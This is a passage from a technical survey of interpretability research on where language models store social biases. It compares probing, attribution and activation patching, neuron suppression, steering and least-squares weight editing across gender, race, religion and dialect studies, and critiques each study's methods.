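Patching and suppression measure how altering a model's activations changes its output, while probing tests what information the unaltered activations contain. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations at one layer. If a probe can predict from the activations at "nurse" that the model will prefer "she", those activations carry information about the preference. Probes often point to later layers than causal tracing does, partly because they detect information whether or not it affects the output.

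### What a successful probe shows

A probe can detect information that doesn't affect a model's output. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that a probe of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model identified the gender of the name signed at the end of a message with up to 72% accuracy, although the name had no effect on the model's outputs.

The probe may also learn the association itself. Even if the activations at an occupation word identify the word but contain nothing about gender, a flexible probe can memorise from its training examples that "nurse" goes with "she" and "plumber" with "he". Researchers may then attribute the association to the model when only the probe has learned it.

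Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking probes by measuring their selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task. The control task gives each word a random label, so the probe has to learn the pairings itself. Linear probes, which only weight and add up the activations, were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

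*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows why probes need a control task. In one version of Gemma 2, a neural-network probe for the colours of objects had the right answer among its top ten guesses 88% of the time. On the control task it did so 96% of the time, so the 88% was not evidence that the model encoded colour.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, point out that a weak probe is also hard to interpret. They score a probe by how often it ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other, where 0.5 is chance. Probes score close to 1 on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", where the pronoun identifies the group, but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text.

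Suppose three in ten sentences reveal gender, and the probe classifies those perfectly. In a random pair with one sentence from each group, both sentences reveal gender 9% of the time and only one does 42% of the time. The probe ranks all of these pairs correctly if neutral sentences score midway between the groups. It ranks the remaining 49% correctly half the time, so its best possible score is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. Uninformative text can therefore produce a low score even if the model encodes gender clearly, and so can too few examples.

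### Probing MLP outputs for nine social attributes

In *Fairness Mediator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied probes to MLP layers. They treated the MLP as a memory and supposed that a concept such as "violence" acts as a key, for which the layer returns a value representing a social group. They used ChatGPT to generate up to 100 stereotyped concepts for each of nine attributes, including age, race and religion, and ten prompts per concept, such as "The violence was carried out by a".

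For every prompt, the researchers recorded each layer's MLP output at the last token and the probability the model gave each group as the next word. They trained a separate probe for each layer to predict those probabilities from the MLP output. Each probe was a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on 800 prompts and tested on 200.

In the 32-layer LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, the probes' F1 scores tended to rise with depth, usually with a dip in the last two layers. For physical appearance, F1 averaged 0.85 over all layers and 0.92 over the best nine, all between layers 19 and 30. For race, which has more groups to choose from, the average was 0.39. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the middle and deeper MLP layers encode most stereotypes.

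The rise with depth is weak evidence for this, because information about the next word has to reach the last token no matter where the association is stored. The same is true of the late sites in causal tracing. An early MLP at "violence" could be the source, but the probes do not cover that token.

The probes could also have memorised some of the answers. The paper does not say that the training and test prompts used different concepts, so a probe could have learned which group the model preferred for "violence" and given the same answer when the word appeared in a new sentence. The paper also does not report a control task.

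### From the probe to an intervention

Xiao and colleagues then use the probes to change the model's answers. They choose the nine layers with the highest F1 for each attribute (eleven in a 13-billion-parameter model). While the model processes a question, the following happens at each chosen layer:

1. The method adds a little random noise to the MLP output.
2. The probe predicts a probability $p_i$ for each of the $n$ groups, and the method measures how far these are from an equal split.
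3. If the distance is below 0.03, the model continues with this output.
4. Otherwise, the method moves every entry of the output by a small fixed step, in the direction that the probe's gradient indicates will reduce the distance.
5. It pulls back any entry that has moved beyond a set limit and returns to step 2, for up to 20 rounds.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equal split:

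$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\ln(n\,p_i)$$

For two groups at 80% and 20%, $D$ is 0.19, so the method adjusts the output. At 60% and 40%, it is 0.02, and the method stops. The limit in step 5 is a multiple of the layer's usual variation. The researchers used a tenth of the BBQ questions to choose a multiple between 3 and 9 for each attribute.

The table gives BBQ bias scores for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B. Counterfactual data augmentation, which fine-tunes the model on text with swapped group words, was the strongest of the six rival methods.

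| Method | Age, ambiguous | Age, settled answer | Religion, ambiguous | Religion, settled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.86% | 4.52% | 9.68% | 10.14% |
| Random perturbation | 11.92% | 3.96% | 9.11% | 11.05% |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 2.15% | 1.14% | 2.57% | 2.53% |
| Fairness Mediator | 0.07% | 0.35% | −1.29% | −1.19% |

Fairness Mediator reduced the size of the bias scores by an average of 80% on ambiguous questions and 84% on those with a settled answer, across all nine attributes. Random perturbation left the scores almost unchanged, so the probe's direction matters. This is causal evidence that the information the probes detect affects the answers, but it doesn't show that the chosen layers store that information.

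The method left accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, unchanged to two decimal places in all four models tested. Xiao and colleagues credit the stopping rule, which leaves the activations alone when the probe detects no strong preference for a group. But the method tripled the time per question in the 13-billion-parameter model, from 0.05 to 0.15 seconds.

The BBQ results are less reassuring. Accuracy fell by 3.63%. At the chosen settings, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 37.5% of age questions and 32.6% of religion questions correctly. Both are close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, so its near-zero bias scores mean little. The religion bias score on settled questions was also unstable, at −1.19% with the chosen multiple of 7 but 6.14% with 6 and 6.71% with 9.

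### How easily a probe can learn gender

A probe can reach 95% accuracy on two layers but need 50 examples for one and 5,000 for the other. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) captures this difference using minimum description length, which treats probing as sending labels to someone who already has the activations.

The first block of labels costs $\log_2 C$ bits per label, where $C$ is the number of classes, so two genders cost one bit each. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 0.15 bits at 90% and 3.3 bits at 10%. They retrain the probe after every block. If the first block has $N_1$ labels, the length of the message is

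$$L_{\text{online}}=N_1\log_2 C+\sum_{j>N_1}\left(-\log_2 p_j\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the most recently trained probe gives to label $j$. Compression is the length without a probe divided by $L_{\text{online}}$. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, but its values only make sense this way round.) If 1,000 labels take 200 bits, compression is 5. A probe that learns quickly gives a shorter message and a higher compression.

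Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured how well the activations of encoder models, including BERT and RoBERTa, reveal the gender of the people described in 396,347 short biographies. Compression, their measure of this, fell across the layers and, near the end, dropped below that of the same architecture with random weights. It then rose sharply to its highest value in the final layer.

The researchers define gender bias as compression clearly above the random-weight level. But biographies usually reveal a person's gender through names and pronouns, and a model needs that information to process the text. Much of what the probe detects is probably this definitional gender, so high compression does not show that a layer links "nurse" to women.

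Debiasing BERT-large by training it from the start on text with swapped gender words reduced final-layer compression from 23.08 to 11.98. Applying the same method to an already trained model reduced compression only to 20.34. Gender was still easy to read in the model trained from the start, since each label took only 0.08 bits instead of 0.04.

In BERT-base, further training with more dropout improved the StereoSet icat score, which tests the model's output, from 62.0 to 66.5. But it also made gender easier to read from the model, with that measure rising from 23.47 to 24.63. Fine-tuning to predict occupations from biographies made gender much harder to read in every model, without any debiasing.

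### Attribution patching

Comparing what a probe can read with what affects the output requires a measure of influence for every layer. Activation patching provides one, but it needs a separate run for each component. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a faster approximation that needs only a clean run, a corrupted run and one calculation of gradients. If $m$ is a score for the output and $a$ an activation, the estimated effect of patching is

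$$\text{Attr}=\nabla_{a_{\text{corr}}}m\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corr}})$$

Attribution patching multiplies the slope of the score by the change in a neuron's activation. If the activation is 0.5 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, and the score rises by 0.4 per unit, the estimated change in the score is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. Integrated gradients averages the slope over many points, whereas attribution patching takes it only at the corrupted value and assumes it stays constant.

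Attribution patching works best for small changes. Nanda found it accurate for attention heads in GPT-2 small but poor for the residual stream. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured its error for the five most important components on three tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, and found it was between 20% and 53% of the range of true effects. The error came mainly from nonlinear responses in the layers after the patch, so estimates for early layers are more exposed to it than estimates for layers near the output.

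### Comparing the two in multilingual models

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compares probing with attribution patching in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It uses a version of BBQ in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish that covers six social categories. In one item, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. Another version of the item settles the answer by adding that the grandson was struggling with the app.

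Each probing example was a question with a settled answer, followed by either the correct answer or the stereotypical one. A linear probe classified the two cases from the residual stream, averaged over all tokens. It did best at layer 15 of 32 in Llama, with an F1 of 0.845, and between layers 21 and 23 in the other two models. Probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance.

The shuffled-label control suggests that the probe was not just memorising, but it doesn't show that the probe detected stereotypes, because the stereotypical answer was always the wrong one. A model without any stereotypes could still represent whether an answer matches the story, and the probe could use that representation.

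For attribution patching, the score $m$ was the gap between the correct option and its strongest competitor, and the researchers used two contrasts:

- **Evidence injection** compares the settled question with the ambiguous one, to find where the added evidence changes the answer.
- **Stereotype routing** keeps the evidence in place and compares cases where the target answer goes against the stereotype with cases where it fits.

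Attribution was strongest at the final layer in all three models. The probe's peak came earlier, by 53% of the network's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

Part of this gap arises because the researchers patched the residual stream. Replacing it exactly at every position would produce the full effect at any layer, because the rest of the network would run as it did on the clean input. Replacing it only at the last position would always give the full effect after the final layer, as it does in causal tracing. A peak at the end therefore does not show that the last layer contributes most. Evidence injection also measures how the model uses new facts in the text, which differs from using a stereotype.

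Tumurchuluun and colleagues also intervened directly with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express activations as more interpretable features. They switched off 535 features in Llama one at a time, which reduced bias in some cases and increased it in others. A feature's layer explained less than 0.2% of the variation in these effects. The effects were slightly smaller in later layers, so this test does not support the late peak in attribution.

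### Why early information stays readable

Because layers only add to the residual stream, gender information that an early MLP writes at the token "nurse" stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A probe at layer 20 may therefore detect information that layer 3 wrote. Fairness Mediator probes MLP outputs, but this has the same problem, because every MLP takes the residual stream as input and its output can reflect anything already there.

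*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case. In Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, a probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, but intervening had its largest effect at layer 5.

Differences in method account for part of the disagreement over which layers store stereotypes. Causal tracing found a site in early layers, at the word for the occupation or group. A probe at the end of the prompt can detect the association only after attention has copied it there, and may still detect it many layers later. Attribution patching on the residual stream can peak in even later layers. A single association stored in early MLPs could produce all three results.

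Information does not always stay readable in later layers. In the encoder models, gender became harder to read before the final layers. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) used 28 artificial dialogues to study how Llama 3.3 70B represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. A linear probe identified the level of expertise with 79% accuracy at layer 8 of 80, but its accuracy was near chance (25%) by layer 40.

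Patching showed the opposite pattern. Inserting a different level of expertise at layer 8 produced 1% of the full effect on the last layer, while inserting it at layer 40 or later produced more than 90%. In a case like this, choosing layers by probe accuracy, as Fairness Mediator does, would mean choosing layers where intervening has almost no effect.

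## Race, religion, nationality, language and dialect

Most experiments so far have measured gender bias through pronouns. Bias about race, religion, nationality and dialect has to be measured through other outputs, such as the race a model gives an imaginary patient. Studies of these categories often find associations spread over more layers and neurons than those for gender. But these studies usually use different prompts and methods from the gender studies, so it is hard to tell whether models store the associations differently. The closest comparison applies one method to gender and race in the same model.

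### Changing a patient's gender at one site

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked the chat model OLMo-7B-Instruct to write short descriptions of imaginary patients. The model exaggerated real gender differences in disease rates. Among patients whose gender it gave, women made up 94% of those with multiple sclerosis, compared with about 76% in the United States, and 98% of those with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, compared with about 64%.

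To find where the model represents gender, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the prompt "The patient is Male" and recorded the MLP activation at "Male" in one layer. They then inserted it in the same layer at one token of the request for a description. If $p$ is the original probability that the model gives the patient's gender as "Male" and $p_*$ the probability after patching, the rewrite score of the site is

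$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_*-p}{1-p}$$

The score is how much the patch raises the probability, divided by the largest possible increase. If the probability rises from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.47/0.94 = 0.5.

The score, averaged over six conditions that the model associates with women, was highest at layer 18, at the last token of the condition's name. For sarcoidosis and rheumatoid arthritis, an earlier token worked better, perhaps because the model identifies these diseases before the end of the name.

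Ahsan and colleagues then generated 1,000 descriptions per condition with the layer-18 patch in place. The patch did not change the patients' gender at its natural size, but when they multiplied it by 2 or more, every patient became male. The fluency of the text, measured by perplexity under another model, hardly changed.

The researchers got the same result with the activation at "prostate", taken from a request about prostate cancer, as with the activation at "Male". They also tried the "prostate" activation on the Professions templates of Vig and colleagues, using 46 sentences in which the model had written a feminine pronoun. They used 20 of these to choose a scaling factor of 5. With that factor, the patch changed "she" to "he" in 25 of the remaining 26 sentences, and a factor of 7 changed the last one.

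The model therefore seems to represent maleness similarly for diseases and occupations. However, the 46 sentences came from 476 combinations of 17 templates and 28 female-stereotyped occupations, so the model wrote a feminine pronoun less than 10% of the time. If "he" is its usual choice, almost any strong disturbance at the occupation word might restore it. An activation from a gender-neutral disease, scaled by the same factor, would be a good comparison.

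### Control and natural storage

Doubling the activation gives later layers a stronger signal than the word "Male" produces. The result shows that researchers can control the patient's gender from this site, but the model may not normally store the link between sarcoidosis and women there.

The unscaled patch replaces everything the layer-18 MLP would have added at the patched token, including any association with women. If the association depended only on this MLP's output there, the patch should have made female patients less common even without scaling. It didn't, so enough of the association must reach the output by other routes to prevent a drop.

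However, a result in the appendix shows that inserting an activation can change the patients' gender without any scaling. OLMo made only 8% of its colon cancer patients female, and the share rose to 96% when Ahsan and colleagues inserted the activation from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy. But preeclampsia implies a female patient by definition, so this is evidence about definitional gender and not about the exaggerated link between sarcoidosis and women. Suppressing the layer-18 output at "sarcoidosis" would test that link more directly.

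### Race in the same model

In text generated by OLMo, 69% of sarcoidosis patients were Black and 74% of hepatitis B patients were Asian, compared with 37.6% and 21.1% in US studies. For each disease, Ahsan and colleagues used patching to try to change the patient's race to each of three others. Patches had the largest effects at layer 4 and layers 18 to 20. The researchers concluded that race is more distributed than gender, because single-layer patches were less effective for race and patching several neighbouring layers together helped.

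The detailed results only partly support this. The table gives the share of patients who belonged to the target group after patching, averaged here over the three targets.

| Disease and layer | One layer, unscaled | One layer, ×2 | One layer, ×5 | With one neighbour on each side | With up to five on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B, layer 4 | 61% | 78% | 67% | 25% | 77% |
| Hepatitis B, layer 19 | 12% | 20% | 38% | 53% | 55% |
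| Sarcoidosis, layer 4 | 76% | 76% | 70% | 44% | 74% |
| Sarcoidosis, layer 19 | 43% | 52% | 56% | 77% | 80% |

Patching more layers helped at layer 19, but at layer 4, adding one neighbouring layer on each side made the patch much less effective, and the widest window did no better than patching layer 4 alone. Without scaling, the patch at layer 4 changed most patients' race, whereas the "Male" patch at layer 18 did not change their gender.

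The averages hide large differences between groups. At layer 4, one unscaled patch made 98% of the model's hepatitis B patients Hispanic, but the corresponding patch made only 13% Caucasian. At layer 19, an unscaled patch made 1% Hispanic, but also patching one neighbouring layer on each side raised the figure to 98%. The researchers used a single prompt per disease for these tests, so some of the differences may depend on its wording.

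They then tested whether an assigned race or gender affects a medical judgement. OLMo read hospital summaries of patients with anxiety and judged whether they were at risk of depression. Patching in "Black" instead of "White" raised the share judged at risk by 8.25 percentage points on average, compared with 4.3 points when the prompt stated the patient's race. For gender, the difference between women and men was 3.5 points with patching and 3.6 with a statement. The race patch was scaled to twice its natural size, so it may exaggerate how the model treats real patients. Its effect also varied considerably between prompts. These patches replaced the residual stream, so they don't test the role of MLPs.

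A stereotype links a group to an attribute, so a model's representation of a patient as male or Black is not one by itself. A follow-up study comes closer to finding such a link. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 2 that respond to text about Black people. These features responded to "African American" and also to words like "incarceration". Strengthening them increased the model's estimate of the risk that a patient would become "belligerent". Attempts to reduce bias through such features had mixed results.

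### Race and ethnicity cues in the last layers

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, searched for individual neurons in Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, and C-REACT, a set of sentences from clinical notes. Some of the notes state a patient's race directly. Others contain only indirect cues, such as the need for a Spanish interpreter. The search had three steps:

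1. A linear probe learns to identify the group from the final layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens. This gives one direction per group.
2. The researchers compare that direction with the output vector of every neuron in the last four MLP layers, and keep the 20 neurons whose vectors point most nearly the same way.
3. They convert each neuron's output vector into scores for the words in the vocabulary, a technique called the logit lens, and keep the neuron only if its top words fit the group.

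The remaining neurons favoured words related to different aspects of a group. In Llama, one favoured Chinese place names and another Chinese surnames. All three models had neurons for Native Americans that favoured words like "colonial", and one of Qwen's neurons for Black people favoured "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". Direct and indirect cues also led to different words. For White patients, indirect cues led mostly to words related to Russia and Eastern Europe, because Russian was the most common language mentioned in their notes.

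Hu and colleagues conclude that models distribute race over many internal units. They found a variety of neurons but searched only the last four layers, so their results can't show how widely race is distributed across layers. Any topic with a large vocabulary might produce several neurons for different aspects. The neurons for a group didn't always respond most to text about that group. In Llama and Qwen, those for Latinos were clearly active on text about Latinos, but several sets of neurons for Asians and Native Americans had weak or negative activations on text about the matching group.

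To test whether the neurons affect predictions, the researchers asked each model to infer a patient's race from an indirect cue. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made the same mistake 27 times, while Mistral labelled 16 White patients as Black. The researchers then set the activations of the neurons for the wrong group to strongly negative values, at five times their normal size.

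When applied to neurons found through direct mentions of race, this eliminated the wrong label. Qwen then gave the correct answer for all of these patients, Llama for about 80% and Mistral for 75%. Targeting neurons found through indirect cues had less effect, even though the test also used indirect cues. At 20 times the normal activation, 63% of Qwen's answers named none of the groups.

This is also evidence of control. Neurons near the output that raise the probability of the word "Asian" will make that answer unlikely if their activations become negative enough, whatever caused the mistake. In Llama, the Asian neurons found through direct mentions had a negative average activation (−0.59) on White patients it mislabelled as Asian. On average, they were making the wrong answer less likely before the researchers intervened, so they probably didn't cause it.

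The percentages also cover only patients whom the models had misclassified, so they don't show whether Llama could still identify patients who were Asian. The task is an odd test of stereotyping, because even a correct answer requires guessing a person's race from a language or country.

### Bias neurons in four languages

Gamboa and colleagues studied more categories in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. They used versions of CrowS-Pairs in English, Chinese, German and Filipino, covering seven dimensions of bias, including religion and nationality. With the signed version of IG², they selected the 500 highest-scoring neurons for each language and dimension.

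In Llama, most of these neurons were in the last two of 32 layers, except those for disability, which were concentrated in layers 1–2, 7–8 and 11. As in the earlier neuron studies, the concentration in late layers may be partly due to the method.

The researchers then measured overlap, the share of the 500 neurons that two dimensions have in common. The table gives each dimension's average overlap with the other six.

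| Dimension | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 22.4% | 48.6% | 50.5% |
| Nationality | 38.2% | 39.7% | 60.1% |
| Gender | 34.5% | 44.4% | 36.5% |
| Socioeconomic status | 38.8% | 41.5% | 59.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 28.5% | 37.3% | 59.9% |
| Age | 25.5% | 42.4% | 47.6% |
| Disability | 14.2% | 38.6% | 49.8% |

Two random sets of 500 neurons would overlap by about 0.1%, so the same neurons matter for many dimensions. Gamboa and colleagues suggest that gender, nationality and class are central to how models represent social bias in general. The table doesn't support this consistently, since religion has the largest overlap in Olmo and gender has the smallest in Gemma.

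The shared neurons may also have little to do with bias. Every prompt required the model to fill in a blank with one word, so some neurons may help it choose between two candidates. A comparison with harmless word pairs would test this.

Pairs of languages shared fewer neurons than pairs of dimensions did, with overlaps from 6.6% to 30.6%. The highest overlap was between English and Chinese in Llama, while pairs that included Filipino consistently had low overlap. The researchers attribute this to the smaller amount of Filipino in the training data. But their Filipino sentences cover only gender and sexual orientation, whereas the sentences in the other three languages cover all seven dimensions. The low overlap could therefore come from the choice of stereotypes rather than the language.

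### How a damaged model can appear less biased

The table shows how suppressing the selected neurons affected bias on ambiguous BBQ questions and accuracy on tests of general knowledge.

| Model | BBQ bias score | Reduction in bias | Knowledge accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 → 0.07 | 85% | 53.5% → 43.2% | −10.29 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 → 0.47 | 22% | 57.1% → 52.7% | −4.41 points |
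| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 → 0.29 | 26% | 41.0% → 39.5% | −1.51 points |

The model with by far the largest reduction in bias also lost the most knowledge. The BBQ formula shows how the two can be connected. The error rate on ambiguous questions is the share of answers that name a person, so the formula simplifies to

$$s_{\text{AMB}}=\frac{n_{\text{biased}}-n_{\text{counter}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $n_{\text{counter}}$ is the number of answers that go against the stereotype. Random guesses fit the stereotype as often as they go against it, so on average they add nothing to the score. If a model starts guessing on half of the questions and answers the rest as before, its bias score is cut in half.

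Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions with 70 stereotypical answers, 10 that go against the stereotype and 20 "Unknown". Its score is (70 − 10)/100 = 0.60. If damage makes it answer 50 of the questions at random, the expected score falls to 0.30, although the model is no fairer on the other 50.

A rough calculation suggests that guessing alone doesn't explain the result for Llama. The knowledge questions have four options, so guessing would get 25% of them right. A fall from 53.5% to 43.2% would result if the model guessed on 36% of questions. Guessing at the same rate on BBQ would reduce the bias score by 36%, well short of the observed 85%. However, suppression may have damaged BBQ answers more than others, since the researchers selected the neurons using prompts that involve a choice between groups of people. BBQ accuracy would help to determine whether it did, but the results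 include only bias scores.

The choice of questions may also make the reductions look larger. The overall score is a weighted average over the 150 stereotypes on which the original model was most biased. Because their bias scores started out unusually high, even random changes to the model's answers would tend to lower them.

The reductions also varied between languages. In English, bias fell by 86% in Llama but 11% in Gemma and 10% in Olmo. The German version of BBQ tests only gender, and the Filipino version tests only gender and sexual orientation, so only the English and Chinese questions cover religion and nationality. The scores combine these two with the other dimensions. The study locates neurons for religious and national stereotypes but doesn't show separately how much suppressing them reduces those biases.

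### Judging speakers by their dialect

A model can also treat people differently because of how they write, even if the text never mentions a group. Sociolinguists study this kind of bias in people with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two languages or dialects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*.

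They used tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent". With $t_i^{\text{AAE}}$ and $t_i^{\text{SAE}}$ for the two versions of text $i$, the association between adjective $x$ and African American English is

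$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid t_i^{\text{AAE}})}{P(x\mid t_i^{\text{SAE}})}$$

A positive value means that the adjective is more likely after African American English. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the African American English version and 0.1% after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Dividing the probabilities cancels out how common the adjective is overall.

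Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4. The adjectives most associated with African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "rude". When the researchers asked about Black people directly, GPT-4's top adjectives were all positive, such as "intelligent" and "brilliant". In imaginary criminal trials where the only evidence was a text written by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. Training with human feedback made the stereotypes about named groups more positive but had no clear effect on the associations with dialect.

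Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied the method to ten models and to judgements about housing. All ten models linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than Standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, did better than Standard American English when the models judged tenants but worse when they judged possible roommates. They infer that race and prestige both contribute to the bias. If so, dialect bias may combine several associations that a model could store in different places.

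Both studies measure output probabilities, so they establish the bias without locating it inside the model.

### Tracing and steering a preference for Standard English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) looks for the layers that cause a related bias, the tendency of models to continue African American English text in Standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models tested preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The models had 14 to 70 billion weights, more than most models in the studies of MLPs.

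The researchers used a version of causal tracing. They added noise to the tokens that mark the dialect, such as "ain't nobody", and restored the residual stream at those tokens one layer at a time. In each model, they selected the four layers where restoration most favoured the continuation in African American English.

They then steered the models by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at selected layers while the models ran. To get each layer's vector, they averaged the difference between activations for the two versions of 7,000 texts. Adding this vector pushes the model towards African American English. They used a larger push in layers where restoration had a larger effect.

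When the context was in African American English, steering raised the share of continuations that matched the dialect by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50% and 66%. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights raised it by 6 to 12 points. Three native speakers compared continuations with and without steering for 200 contexts. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and the original 9.8%. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than the sampling error, but in one model perplexity on Standard English rose by 19%.

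The choice of layers helped, but less than these figures suggest. The researchers also used log-probabilities to measure the overall preference for Standard English, which fell by 7% to 21% when they steered the traced layers. Steering four random layers achieved 30% to 70% of that reduction, depending on the model. The traced layers also had an advantage because the researchers adjusted the steering strength for each of them but used the same strength for all the random layers.

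*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* restores and steers the residual stream, which includes attention's output as well as that of the MLPs, so it does not locate the bias in MLPs. The tracing also may not find where the preference for Standard English is stored. Restoring "ain't nobody" gives the model evidence that the writer uses African American English, which should make a matching continuation more likely even in an unbiased model. The selected layers may only carry information about the dialect of the context.

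Steering also changes how the model writes, but not what it associates with the dialect's speakers. A steered model could continue text in African American English and still associate the dialect's speakers with laziness. The matched-guise test would be a natural way to check for this.

### Why race may look more distributed

Some of the difference between race and gender may come from the number of categories. Suppose a patch completely removes the association between hepatitis B and Asian patients, and the model then chooses evenly among four groups. The target group would reach only 25%. With two genders, an equally successful patch would bring the target gender to 50%. The patch for race would look weaker even if each association were stored at a single site.

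Race also has more varied cues. "Black" and "African American" can refer to the same group, as can "White" and "Caucasian". Models may split these names into different numbers of tokens, which complicates any patch at a single position. Countries, languages and surnames are also cues, and Hu and colleagues found separate neurons for several of them.

Some words for race have other meanings. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tests the idea that models trained to be safe can miss the racial meaning of "black" and "white". The researchers recorded the activations of both words in "Race: black and white" and inserted them into prompts that tested for hidden associations. Inserting them in layers 5 to 14 reduced one measure of the association between "black" and negativity from 100% to 75%, and was more effective in early layers than in late ones. Some layers that appear important for race may therefore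 determine whether "black" refers to a person or a colour.

English pronouns also don't mark race. A sentence about a nurse often needs "he" or "she", so researchers can compare two short, common words after the same prompt. A sentence about a patient usually doesn't mention race, so to measure racial associations, researchers have to ask the model for a label or compare adjectives or whole sentences. These outputs can depend on different neurons near the end of the network, even if the model uses the same representation of race in earlier layers.

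Studies that use the same kind of sentence for race and gender find smaller differences between the two. In GPT-2 medium, Xu and colleagues found that early MLPs mattered over a wider range of layers for race than for gender. In the newer models that Yahia and colleagues traced, the results were broadly similar for both.

A fairer test would compare race with something that has as many categories and names but no stereotypes, such as a patient's home state. If patches for home state also needed several layers, the number of categories and cues would be a better explanation than anything specific to race.

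## Editing weights by formula: least squares and projection

Patching, suppression and steering change a model's activations while it runs, so the bias returns when the intervention stops. Editing the weights makes the change permanent and adds no computation at run time. Cai and colleagues' LSDM (Least Square Debias Method) and Limisiewicz and colleagues' DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation) each use a formula to calculate such an edit for gender bias. Both teams chose a band of layers by causal tracing and changed only the output matrices of the MLPs in that band.

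LSDM changes the matrix's output for particular occupations, while DAMA removes certain directions from the output for any input. Both greatly reduce the preference for stereotypical pronouns. However, LSDM works best in low layers and DAMA edits high ones, so the results seem to conflict about where models store the bias.

### Keys, targets and text to preserve

LSDM adapts MEMIT, the method for editing facts introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. It treats an MLP's output matrix $W_0$ as a key-value memory and needs three sets of vectors, each stored as the columns of a matrix:

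- $E$ holds the keys for occupations.
- $V^*$ holds the unbiased values that the edited matrix should return for them.
- $P$ holds the keys for all other text, whose values should stay as they are.

To obtain the occupation keys, Cai and colleagues had the model generate sentences about 299 occupations, 30 female-stereotyped and 269 male-stereotyped. For each occupation, the model continued a prompt such as "The nurse" or "The engineer" thousands of times. From the least predictable continuations, they kept the 20 per occupation that produced the largest gaps between "he" and "she", for a total of 5,980 sentences. They ran each sentence through the model and recorded the input to the output matrix at the occupation's last token. They averaged this vector over versions of the sentence with different text in front, so that it would represent the occupation rather than one particular context.

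The target values are MLP outputs at the occupation token, found by gradient descent for each sentence without changing any weights. Each output should lead the model to give "he" and "she" the same probability while keeping their sum and the probabilities of all other words unchanged. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", so each should get 12.75%.

The target makes no exception for definitional gender. If "actress" were one of the edited words, the search would equalise its pronouns too.

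Nobody can list the keys for all other text, but the formula only needs the product $PP^\top$, which describes how strongly ordinary text uses each direction. The researchers estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia.

### Deriving the least-squares update

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should return the new values for occupations and the old values for everything else. Because keys overlap, it usually can't do both exactly. LSDM therefore minimises the total squared error:

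$$\|\hat W E-V^*\|^2+\|\hat W P-W_0P\|^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ is zero:

$$(\hat W E-V^*)E^\top+(\hat W P-W_0P)P^\top=0$$

Writing the edited matrix as $\hat W=W_0+\Delta$ turns the second bracket into $\Delta P$. Collecting the terms that contain $\Delta$ on one side gives

$$\Delta\,(EE^\top+PP^\top)=V^*E^\top-W_0EE^\top$$

and so

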